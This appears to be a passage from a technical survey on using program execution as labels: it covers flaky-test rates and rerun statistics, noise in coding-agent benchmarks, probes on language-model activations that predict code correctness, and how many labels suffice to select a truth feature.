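Gruber and colleagues ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 Python projects 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random order. They found 7,571 flaky tests, or 0.86%, in 4.5% of the projects. Test order caused 59% of the flakiness. A typical case is a test that fails because an earlier test left a setting changed. Problems in the test environment, such as a dependency that failed to install, caused 28%. The remaining 13% came mostly from networks and random numbers, which accounted for 79 of the 100 such tests the researchers inspected by hand.

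The Apache projects are mostly written in Java and include many servers, which helps explain why waiting and thread timing were the main causes of flaky tests. A researcher who labels Python patches will probably see more flaky tests caused by test order. Running the tests in a fixed order removes this variation, but adding generated tests to catch false passes can bring it back, because a new test may change a setting that an old one relies on.

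### How many runs it takes to find a flaky test

The previous section's formula for n passing tests also applies to n runs of a single test. If the test wrongly fails with probability p on each run, independently of other runs, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 5%, ten runs would miss the flakiness about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 3/p runs.

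| Failure rate p | Chance that ten runs all pass | Runs needed to see a failure with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Gruber and colleagues measured how often each flaky test passed and failed and used a similar formula. They concluded that a researcher would have to run a test at least 170 times to be 95% sure it is not flaky for reasons other than test order. A test that needs 170 runs fails about 1.7% of the time. Ten runs would reveal at most a third of these flaky tests on average. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes a study that ran each test 10,000 times, which gives a 95% chance of detecting a failure rate of about 0.03%, and warns that this may still miss rare cases.

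Checking whether a failure is due to flakiness takes far fewer reruns than checking a pass. If a test that normally passes 98% of the time has just failed, one rerun will usually pass and show that the test is flaky. Gruber and colleagues found that a single rerun gave 95% confidence for most tests whose flakiness did not come from the order in which tests ran.

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but environment problems break that assumption. If a server is down, ten runs in the next minute will all fail. Gruber and colleagues saw such failures occur in clusters, so they split their fixed-order runs into ten batches on different machines, hours apart. A researcher who runs a test ten times in a row on one machine may conclude that it fails reliably when the failures came from a temporary problem.

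Small failure rates add up when a patch must pass every test. If a suite has 1,000 independent tests and each fails wrongly once in 1,000 runs, the chance that all pass is 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, so about 63% of suite runs have at least one false failure. With 100 such tests, about 10% do. Micco calculated that, at Google's rate, a project with 1,000 tests would have about 15 flaky failures each time it ran them all.

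### Noise in benchmarks for coding agents

Benchmarks for coding agents run tests in containers with stored dependencies, so their verdicts should vary less than Google's. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the variation by rerunning 1,929 archived evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. The evaluations tested patches from versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and uses test results to compare the versions. They ran each evaluation three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core, always without network access.

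Only two of the 1,929 evaluations gave different verdicts across the three runs with four cores, and only those two had a different majority verdict with a quarter of a core. Both were on one task from Sphinx, a documentation tool. Ding and colleagues put the upper bound on the rate at 0.33%, assuming the evaluations are independent. That assumption is generous because many evaluations test different patches for the same task, and all of them come from only three projects.

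Moving to another environment changed more verdicts. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six runs disagreed with the verdict in the archive. Nine of these involved Sphinx tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach. Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The other seven were on one Django task, had no identified cause and did not recur on a second machine. When Ding and colleagues tried newer versions of the containers, the majority verdict changed for 16 evaluations (0.8%). Repeated runs in one container would have revealed almost none of these changes.

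*GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of 110 tasks in a networked game engine, reports that regrading all 1,210 submissions reproduced every verdict and that the reference solutions passed in all 220 runs. By the formula above, if submissions are independent, fewer than about 0.25% would change verdict between two gradings. Well-made tests can apparently give stable labels even for software that involves a network and several players' machines.

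Memory limits caused larger differences in an experiment at Anthropic. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, under six resource settings, with the model and everything else unchanged. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. Between these two settings, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

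Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that point, the score rose faster than errors fell, because agents could now use approaches that needed more memory. In a similar test on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts each, scores differed by only 1.54 points between the normal memory and five times as much. The experiment shows that whether a task counts as solved can depend on the size of the machine. It does not show how many finished patches would have changed label, because the limits applied while the agents worked as well as during grading.

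Scores also vary because an agent does not write the same patch each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. This variation affects comparisons between models but not execution labels, because each label applies to one patch that the agent has already written.

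Using models to write extra tests for a dataset may add flaky tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares tests written by agents and by people in open-source projects. It reports that an automated check of the code flagged possible flakiness more often in the agents' tests (an average rate of 0.435, against 0.301). Agents were more likely to use random values or files without controlling them. The check detects suspicious patterns, so these figures are not rates of actual flaky failures.

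### What to do with an unstable result

The simplest way to handle flaky tests is to run every test several times on the reference patch and discard any whose result changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a third verdict, "indeterminate", for cases where the test system is at fault. It cites a study of automated software builds in which developers reran 3.2% of builds and 67.73% of those changed outcome, so at least 2.2% of all builds were flaky. Discarding flaky tests keeps the remaining labels clean, but it mostly removes large tests and tests of code that uses threads or networks, so a probe that does well on what is left may do worse on that kind of code.

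Running tests on the reference patch also does not reveal flakiness caused by the model's patch. Suppose the model's patch updates a shared variable without a lock and gives the wrong result in one run out of 20. The reference patch passes every time, and a single run of the model's patch has a 95% chance of missing the bug, so the researcher has to rerun the model's patch as well.

Another option is to take a majority vote over several runs. If a test fails wrongly 5% of the time, it will fail at least two of three runs 0.7% of the time. The vote should be on each test, not on the whole suite. For the suite of 1,000 tests described above, a correct patch fails 63% of runs, so a majority vote over three runs of the suite would reject it 69% of the time. Voting on each test would reject it about 0.3% of the time.

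Google lets developers mark a test so that it reports a failure only if it fails three times in a row. This rule is risky for labelling patches because, although a correct patch almost never fails three times by chance, a patch with a bug that appears in half of all runs would pass 87.5% of the time.

When the source of nondeterminism can be controlled, fixing the environment is better than taking a majority vote over repeated runs, because it removes the variation instead of averaging it. But the result then holds only for that environment. For example, a program may work only when a set iterates in alphabetical order. If the researcher fixes a hash seed that gives this order, the program will pass every run but fail for many users with other seeds. The runs support the label "this patch passes its tests in this container with hash seed 0", but not "this patch is correct".

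A fixed environment can also reject correct patches every time. Ding and colleagues rebuilt a grading setup that blocks the network and supplies only the library versions that the reference patch needs. They tried it on 11 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose reference patches changed a dependency, and all 11 reference patches passed. Of 15 other patches that had passed with their own dependencies, six failed all three runs. On one task, patches from three different models each used a library version that the reference patch did not. Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected problems, so 6 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens.

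The last option is to reword the statement so that it describes a frequency, for example "this test passes in at least 95 of 100 runs". The researcher then runs the test 100 times and counts the passes. This works well when the test's true pass rate is far from the threshold. A test with a true pass rate of 99% will meet the threshold more than 99.9% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% will meet it only about 6% of the time. A test at exactly 95% will meet it 62% of the time, so its label is close to a coin flip. Researchers should leave out items whose count falls near the threshold, or run them many more times.

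Rewording a claim can also make random programs usable. "`f(random.randint(1, 30))` returns at most 10" has no stable label, but "this call returns more than 100 in fewer than one run in ten" does. Only the starting number 27 takes more than 100 steps, so the call returns more than 100 in about one run in 30. The researcher can estimate this frequency from a few thousand runs or compute it exactly by trying all 30 starting numbers.

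### Why a hidden seed does not test latent knowledge

When a model reads the statement "`f(random.randint(1, 30))` returns at most 10", its activations depend only on the text. The random number that decides the label isn't in the text, and Python may not have generated it yet, so the best a probe can do is predict the more common outcome, which here gives 50% accuracy. If a tenth of a balanced dataset consists of such statements, a probe that is perfect on the rest has an expected accuracy of at most 95%.

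Poor performance on these items is therefore no evidence about what the model knows. Success would be more worrying, because it would mean that the label had leaked into the input. This could happen if the researcher wrote the statements after seeing each result and phrased the true ones differently. The same reasoning applies to results that depend on machine speed, thread order or whether a website was online.

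The model can know only the probability. From the code, it could work out that about half the starting numbers finish within ten steps, and a statement about that frequency tests whether it has. Adding `random.seed(42)` to the program makes the result repeatable and, in principle, computable from the text. But the model would have to simulate Python's random-number generator, which takes far too much calculation for a single reading. A model that gets the number right has probably memorised it, since 42 is a very common seed.

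Whether a model could know that a test is flaky depends on the cause. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), reviewers looked at examples of flaky tests and thought a reader could probably spot one that assumed a fixed order in a text version of some data. They thought a reader was unlikely to spot one that failed because a setting had changed elsewhere in the program, since the test's code gave no sign that the setting existed. A researcher who labels tests as flaky or stable should include the relevant program code in the model's input, or a probe may fail because the model lacked information.

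Rerunning tests measures flakiness, but it does not reveal the weak and overly strict tests described in the previous section. The suite that checks `add` only with equal numbers will pass the wrong function on every run, and rerunning tests will not fix the roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI judged broken. Finding such systematic errors requires new tests, mutants or a specification. Collecting more labels also helps against pure noise, because random mistakes tend to cancel out, but more labels from the same weak suite repeat the same mistake.

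Flaky failures are partly systematic. When every test must pass, they mostly make correct patches appear to fail and seldom make incorrect patches appear to pass. They are also more common in large tests. If patches to network code often fail for this reason, a probe can improve its score by learning to recognise network code. Comparing how often labels change between runs for different kinds of code would show whether this is likely. This comparison requires the result of every run, not just the final label.

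## What probes trained on execution labels have achieved

Most probes trained on execution labels predict whether a program passes its tests. Researchers ask a language model to solve programming problems, run the tests on each solution, and train a probe on the model's activations to tell passing solutions from failing ones. The test suites pass some wrong programs and fail some right ones, so a "correct" program in these experiments is one that passes its benchmark's tests. Several of the probes reach an AUROC close to 0.9, but much of that comes from recognising which problems are hard for the model.

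### A direction for correct code

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) looks for one direction in a model's activations that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. Each training pair combined a benchmark task's reference solution with a model's failed attempt at the same task. The direction summarises how the activations differ across many such pairs, and a new program scores higher the further its activations lie along it. One HumanEval task is to sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and a model's attempt looped over the odd positions instead. The direction ranked the correct program above this attempt, but the model's output probabilities and stated confidence did not.

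In the main test, the probe picks the highest-scoring of four candidate programs for a task, only one of which is correct. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The best accuracy ranged from 41% to 63% across models and benchmarks, and it changed noticeably depending on which tasks were used to fit the direction.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, asked how much of this depended on the way the direction was found. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen-2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama) and tried every combination of the following choices, which makes 576 configurations:

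| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Computing the direction | The difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect programs, or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the pair differences vary most |
| Reading the activations | At the last token, or averaged over the program's tokens |
| Prompt while fitting | The task and program alone, a request to consider how correct the code is, or an instruction to write a correct or an incorrect program |
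| Prompt while testing | The task and program alone, or the request to consider how correct the code is |
| Source of the fitting pairs | The same benchmark, MBPP+ (a set of short Python problems), or tasks written by a language model |
| Test benchmark | HumanEval, or BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that call external libraries |
| Model | The four above |

No configuration was best everywhere. With average differences and the plain prompt, averaging over the program's tokens gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% at the last token. On HumanEval the last token was better, with 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64%. The only choice that did better on both benchmarks was using average differences instead of PCA. The 2025 setup, which combined PCA with the last token, reached only 40% to 43% on BigCodeBench.

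The source of the fitting pairs also mattered. Averaged over the other choices, the accuracy on each benchmark was:

| Source of the fitting pairs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+ | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted on a mismatched type of task did no better than chance. A direction that represented program correctness should not depend so heavily on the source of its examples.

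### Isolating the bug

The programs in a pair differed in much more than the bug. In the HumanEval example, the reference solution is a single expression, while the failed attempt uses a loop and different variable names. The correct program was also always the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one always came from a model, so the direction could partly reflect whether a model wrote the code.

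Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove such differences by mutating the reference solutions. They applied 20 kinds of small change, such as replacing == with != or deleting a statement, then ran the tests on every mutant and kept only those that failed. This left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

A direction fitted on the BigCodeBench mutants separated reference solutions from mutants of new tasks with 83.3% accuracy. But when choosing among the benchmark's own four candidates, it succeeded only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted on the ordinary pairs. Part of this loss came from the choice of layer, since the layer that best separates mutants is not the one that best ranks independent attempts. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench itself raised the accuracy to 32.9%. On HumanEval, fitting on mutants instead of ordinary pairs lowered accuracy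 only from 52.8% to 47.6%.

They also had a language model rewrite the mutants with different names and structure, keeping only the rewrites that failed their tests in the same way as the original mutants. Adding these rewrites made almost no difference (19.0% on BigCodeBench).

The paper's explanation is that telling a program from a slightly damaged copy is a different task from judging an independent attempt, and it acknowledges that the artificial bugs may not resemble the mistakes models make. Ordinary pairs may instead work better because they contain cues unrelated to correctness, such as authorship, which mutants of a reference solution lack. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but a feature that represents correctness should rank a correct program above both a mutant and an independent failed attempt. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on mutants ranked correct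 programs above mutants but not above independent failed attempts.

### Predicting success before any code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The model made one attempt at each of 444 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and solved 178. Over 50 random splits, with the layer chosen using only the training data, the probe predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

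Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, so Di Cicco checked how much of the probe's performance prompt length could explain. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. After he removed the part of each activation that length could predict linearly, the probe still reached 0.842.

That rules out prompt length as the main explanation, but not difficulty. The probe reads the activations before the model has written a program, and of two answers sampled from the same prompt, one could pass and the other fail. So the probe can at best estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed.

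LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. If a model solved 80 of 100 easy problems, 30 of 100 medium ones and 10 of 100 hard ones, its overall pass rate would be about the same as Qwen3-4B's, and a score based only on the tier would have an AUROC of 0.82. Di Cicco did not report such a baseline, so it is unclear how much the activations add to the tier. They may well add something, such as whether the model has learned the algorithm a problem needs, but that is information about the model's abilities, not about whether a particular program is correct.

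### Reading whole programs and single lines

If correctness shows up at different points while a model writes code, a probe that reads the whole sequence of activations should do better than one that reads a single token. Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), tested this with four open models: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-20b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Olmo 3.1. Each model wrote ten answers to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. The thesis used 60% of the problems for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept all ten answers to a problem in the same split.

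Klassert's single-token probes were nonlinear models, either ensembles of decision trees or small neural networks, and the two types performed about equally well. At the best token, they reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, depending on the model, and 0.64 to 0.73 on BigCodeBench. The probe on Qwen3-Coder already reached 0.863 at the first token of the answer, compared with 0.903 at the last token of the code, which suggests that the program added little information beyond what the problem provided.

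The thesis also reports an F1 score of 0.96 on Nemotron's LiveCodeBench answers. But about 87.5% of the labelled answers were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would score 0.93.

The sequence probes used an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series of inputs one at a time. They did worse than single-token probes for all four models on LiveCodeBench. With full sequences, they did better in only one of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Keeping only the activations at line breaks, or only those where the model was especially certain or uncertain about the next token, did not consistently improve the results either. Klassert thinks neighbouring tokens carry much the same information, so longer inputs mostly add noise.

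Tests label whole programs, so training a probe to find faulty lines requires a further step. Klassert asked another model to repair each failing program with as few edits as possible, then ran the tests on the result. If the repaired program passed, Klassert labeled the changed lines as faulty. In a hand check of 100 samples, the labels matched the location of the bug nearly 90% of the time. Passing the tests confirms that the repair works, but not that every edit was necessary, so a line can be labeled faulty just because the model renamed a variable in it.

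The probe then ranked the lines of programs already known to be wrong. The table shows how often at least one faulty line came first, or among the first three:

| Model and ranking | First line | First three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 61.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder, random order | 37.7% | 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 49.4% | 70.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, random order | 19.4% | 38.4% |

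Random order does well on Qwen3-Coder's failing programs because 42% of their lines counted as faulty. For gpt-oss-20b, the share was 17%. Problem difficulty can't explain the probe's advantage, because the ranking compares only lines of the same program. Line length might explain some of it. The probe gave each line the score of its highest-scoring token, so a long line has more chances to score high and more chances to contain an edited token. Ranking the lines by length would show how much this matters, but the only baseline was random order.

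The results were much weaker on a mixture of correct programs and programs with small bugs, where at most about 1% of the lines were faulty. The F1 score there never exceeded 0.09.

### How a probe scores well by recognising hard problems

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from recognising the problem. To see why this can be so large, imagine that a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems. It solves the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A probe that only recognises the problem gives 0.8 to every attempt at the easy one and 0.2 to every attempt at the hard one. There are ten correct and ten incorrect programs, which make 100 pairs:

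| Correct program | Incorrect program | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 81 | 81 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 | 0 |

The probe has an AUROC of 0.90, but it cannot distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem. Its within-problem AUROC, which uses only the 18 pairs in the middle two rows, is 0.5.

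A pooled AUROC, which compares programs from all problems, is almost insensitive to this failure in real data. One evaluation set contained 1,423 Python programs that Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote for 178 problems, and about 42% passed. That makes roughly 490,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect program. Ten attempts at a problem can form at most 25 such pairs, so fewer than 1% of the pairs come from the same problem.

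Campos and colleagues trained the same linear probe at three places. One was the last token of the prompt, before any code existed. Another was the last token of the code that the model wrote. For the third, they showed the model the problem and the finished program, asked whether the program was correct, and read the activations just before it answered. The scores are AUROCs, averaged over Python, C++ and Java, for probes trained and tested on the same language:

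| Model and token | All pairs | Within a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, end of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder, end of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Coder, before the answer | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss-20b, end of the prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b, end of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the answer | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given no code did as well across all pairs as one given the whole program, but the no-code probe was close to chance on pairs from the same problem. This is what we would expect if problem difficulty explains the result on Qwen3-4B.

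The scores for gpt-oss-20b are the best evidence in these studies of a probe detecting something about the program itself. Seeing the code raised the probe's within-problem AUROC from 0.524 to 0.781. This fell to 0.623 when the researchers trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another, so much of what it had learned was specific to a language. The probe could have learned a stylistic cue associated with failure in that language, or the model may represent correctness somewhat differently in each language.

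When the language changed, within-problem AUROC was 0.58 to 0.64 for every method and both models, while AUROC over all pairs was 0.67 to 0.81. A probe with these scores can help decide which problems need more testing, but it is poor at choosing which of several attempts at one problem to keep.

### Is the program correct, and is the model's verdict correct?

Researchers can also compare what a probe finds about a program's correctness with what the model answers when asked. Campos and colleagues made each model judge its own programs with a single word, "Yes" or "No". They then predicted whether the program was correct and whether the verdict was correct. If a model answers "No" to a faulty program, the verdict is correct and the program is not. The models were mediocre judges, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on incorrect programs) of 57% to 74%.

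The data came from LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, with 454 of the LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. The researchers split the data by problem and used the same split for all three languages. They compared several methods and repeated each experiment with three different test sets.

The simplest method was the model's confidence, measured as the probability of "Yes" when predicting the program and of the chosen answer when predicting the verdict. Others were an ordinary linear probe and a direction computed with PCA from pairs of passing and failing programs.

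Another method looked for the part of the activations that controls the verdict. The researchers ran the model on two programs, copied a small part of the activations from one run into the other, and optimized which part to copy so that the second run gave the first run's answer. This produced six directions for each layer, and a linear probe read only those. A variant copied a program's values along these directions into 16 other runs and measured how consistently they changed the answers. On Qwen3-Coder, the variant did no better than the six-direction probe under language shift, despite the 16 extra runs per program.

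The table gives the AUROC over all pairs when the test language is the same as the training language and when it is new:

| Target and method | Qwen3-Coder, same | Qwen3-Coder, new | gpt-oss-20b, same | gpt-oss-20b, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program: confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Program: linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Program: direction from pairs | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
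| Program: six-direction probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| Verdict: confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Verdict: linear probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Verdict: six-direction probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On a familiar language, the linear probe beat the model's confidence by at least 0.1 in every case. On a new language, most of that lead disappeared for program correctness. The best methods still led by about 0.05 on Qwen3-Coder, but no trained method was significantly better than confidence on gpt-oss-20b. The six-direction probe was the most robust way to predict Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, but not gpt-oss-20b's.

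A feature can control a model's answer without indicating whether the answer is correct. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying these six directions produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of cases. But a probe on the same directions predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than a probe on random directions. A feature that determines the model's answer will match that answer even when the answer is wrong.

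### Moving to another benchmark

Probes for program correctness transferred fairly well between benchmarks. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench scored between 0.575 and 0.656, about as well as probes trained on BigCodeBench itself. In the thesis, Klassert found that holding out one domain of BigCodeBench, such as cryptography, lowered scores by at most about 0.02 on average. Since probes mostly recognise hard problems, this transfer may only mean that hard problems have similar features across domains.

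Probes were much less reliable at predicting whether a model's verdicts were right. The linear probe trained on Qwen3-Coder's BigCodeBench verdicts had an AUROC of 0.639 there and 0.516 on LiveCodeBench. The study's figures suggest that the probe may have mostly learned to trust every "No" more than every "Yes". On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder accepted 71.7% of its programs although only 40.2% passed. Together with the accuracy of its verdicts, these rates imply that its "Yes" was right about 46% of the time and its "No" about 74%, so that rule alone would score about 0.61. On LiveCodeBench, "Yes" was right about 76% of the time and "No" about 74%, so the rule would score about 0.49. These estimates are rough because the rates come from only one of the three test sets, but they are close to the probe's actual scores.

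The six-direction probe could not use this rule because its score depends on how clearly the activations indicate an answer, regardless of which one. When transferred from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, the probe reached 0.695, slightly above the 0.669 for the model's own confidence. When transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, it reached 0.485, below the 0.552 for confidence.

### Program state, outputs and halting

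Execution also provides labels for a program's intermediate states. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes a transformer trained from scratch on programs that move a robot around a grid. In the training text, a few examples of grids before and after the run came before each program, but the states in between never appeared. Jin and Rinard ran the programs to obtain these states and trained a probe to predict them from the model's activations. The probe became more accurate as the model trained.

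A probe can succeed by computing the program's effects itself. Jin and Rinard tested for this by giving the robot's instructions different meanings, as if "turn left" meant "turn right", and computing the states that the same programs would then produce. They trained a new probe to predict these altered states from the same activations. If the probes were computing the effects themselves, they should predict both sets of states about equally well. The altered states were harder to predict, which suggests that the model itself had represented the effects of the original instructions.

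This probe recovers a program's state, so it is not a truth probe. The model was also small and trained only on this one language, so the result may not carry over to general language models. The control would still be useful for truth probes. A researcher could label statements about f(7) with the output of a modified interpreter, such as one where `+` subtracts, and check that a probe does worse on these labels than on the real ones.

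No published experiment seems to have trained a truth probe on statements about outputs or halting, such as "f(7) returns 16" or "f(27) halts within 200 steps". Most of the results above are weakened because each program has a single pass-or-fail label, so anything that predicts the model's success on a problem, such as the problem's difficulty, also predicts the label. Statements about outputs or halting would avoid this. For example, the same program can appear in equally many true and false statements about its outputs, so its difficulty does not predict which are true.

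### Controls for a sound experiment

All attempts at one problem belong on the same side of the split between training and test data, as do all statements about one program. This stops a probe from memorising which problems the model usually fails, but the difficulty effect remains because the probe can still learn to recognise hard problems in general. Attempts at the same problem resemble each other, so an error estimate should resample whole problems, as Campos and colleagues did. They found that repeating an experiment on a different machine could change an AUROC by up to 0.02, so a smaller difference between two probes means little.

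Researchers should report within-problem AUROC, along with the score of a probe given only the prompt. Within-problem AUROC compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, so it needs problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Five correct and five incorrect attempts give 25 pairs to compare, nine correct and one incorrect give nine, and ten correct give none. Researchers will have to sample many more attempts at very easy and very hard problems or leave those problems out. A high within-problem score can still come from a cue such as program length, so it is also worth measuring how well length alone ranks the same pairs.

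The model's own confidence is another necessary baseline, because a probe is evidence of latent knowledge beyond the model's answers only if it does better than those answers. For Qwen3-Coder on a new language, confidence ranked attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 0.629, better than any trained probe. Campos and colleagues also cite work in which probes trained to detect correctness instead tracked the model's own judgement. Comparing a probe's scores with the model's confidence would also reveal this.

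This baseline can be stronger when the model reasons before it answers. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for about 1,100 tokens before judging a program, the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on a sample of 498 programs. A probe that beats a one-word answer may therefore still do worse than an answer given after reasoning.

The most demanding control tests the probe on another kind of execution statement. A researcher could train it on whether programs pass their tests and then apply it, unchanged, to statements about outputs or about halting within a budget. A probe that had learned to detect difficult problems, a model's style or a benchmark's reference solutions should fail on a balanced set of output statements, while one that had learned to detect truth should still work. The probe may also fail because the model did not work out the outputs while reading the statements. Training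 a second probe directly on the output statements helps to distinguish these causes. If the second probe succeeds and the transferred one fails, the information was available and the original probe had learned something else.

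## Choosing among candidate features with few and imperfect labels

Researchers can use execution labels to distinguish a candidate feature that tracks whether a statement is true from one that tracks whether a person would say it is true. They run the code for some statements and keep the candidate that matches the labels more often. A few dozen labels are enough if their errors are random, even when there are many more candidates than Burns expected.

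### Only disagreements separate two candidates

Take the halving-and-tripling function f and the modified version that counts each tripling as two steps, so that it returns 152 for 27 instead of 111. Someone who recognises the function and overlooks the change would judge four statements like this:

| Statement | "This is true" | "A person would say this is true" | Execution label |
|---|---|---|---|
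| f(27) returns 111 | True | True | True |
| f(27) returns −4 | False | False | False |
| The modified function returns 111 for 27 | False | True | False |
| The modified function returns 152 for 27 | True | False | True |

The first two statements raise both candidates' scores equally, so adding more like them would not help the researcher choose. The last two separate the candidates, and the researcher needs both. If every statement on which the candidates disagree were labeled "false", a feature that merely detects modified functions could match the labels just as well with its direction reversed.

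### How many labels are enough

Suppose the two candidates disagree on m labelled statements, and each label is wrong with probability e. On each of these statements, a correct label matches the truth feature and a wrong label matches its rival. So the researcher chooses the wrong feature only if at least half of the m labels are wrong, counting a tie as a wrong choice.

On average, em labels are wrong. For a wrong choice, the number of wrong labels must exceed this average by at least (1/2 − e)m. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent events, limits the chance of such an excess:

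P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−2m(1/2 − e)²)

The bound holds when e is below 1/2 and the errors are independent. With 20 labels and an error rate of 10%, it gives exp(−6.4), or about 0.2%. The exact chance comes from adding up the binomial probabilities of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 20 wrong labels, and is much smaller:

| Labels on which the candidates disagree (m) | Upper bound | Exact chance of a wrong choice |
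|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.16% |
| 20 | 0.17% | 7 in a million |
| 40 | 3 in a million | 2 in 10 billion |

The same labels can also show which end of a direction means "true". A direction and its reverse disagree on every statement, so five labels with a 10% error rate give the right orientation more than 99% of the time.

With 1,024 candidates, the truth feature has 1,023 rivals. The chance that at least one of them beats it is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each rival disagrees with the truth feature on 20 labelled statements, that sum is 1,023 × 0.00000715, or about 0.7%. The 20 statements can differ between rivals, and one statement can count against many rivals.

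The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ with K rivals, the bound requires

m ≥ ln(K/δ) / (2(1/2 − e)²)

For δ = 1% and e = 10%, this gives 37 labels for 1,023 rivals and 665 labels for the 2³⁰⁰ rivals in the sceptic's toy model with 300 facts. But the condition can fail in that model, because some candidates differ from the truth feature on only one fact and so can never disagree with it on 665 different facts. These near-copies are hard to eliminate, though they also make few mistakes on statements like the ones tested.

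Real candidate features are noisier than this. Suppose the truth feature is right on only 70% of the disagreements and its rival is right on the other 30%. With 10% label errors, the labels then match the truth feature 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. The mismatch rate is 34% instead of 10%, and choosing with 20 labels gives the wrong feature about 10% of the time. By the bound, 90 labels are now enough to bring this below 1%.

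Errors that come in groups also weaken the result. If the 20 labels are five statements about each of four programs, and an error in running a program spoils all five of its labels, the researcher effectively has four labels. The chance that at least two of the four are wrong is 5%. The researcher would therefore do better to use the number of programs as the sample size.

### When the candidates rarely disagree

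If two candidates disagree on 5% of statements, a researcher needs about 400 statements to find 20 disagreements on average, and about 550 to be 95% sure of finding 20. The researcher can compute both candidates' scores without labels, and then run code only for the statements on which they disagree. This saves little time for f, which finishes in a fraction of a second, but it helps when the label comes from a large project's test suite. Statements written to mislead people, like those about the modified function, raise the disagreement rate.

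Comparing the candidates on the same statements makes it much less likely that chance will reverse their order. With 10% label errors, the truth feature matches 90% of all labels, and a rival that disagrees with it on 5% of statements matches 86%. If a researcher measured each candidate on its own sample of 400 statements, chance would reverse the order about 4% of the time. On one shared sample that contains 20 disagreements, the probability of a reversal is 7 in a million.

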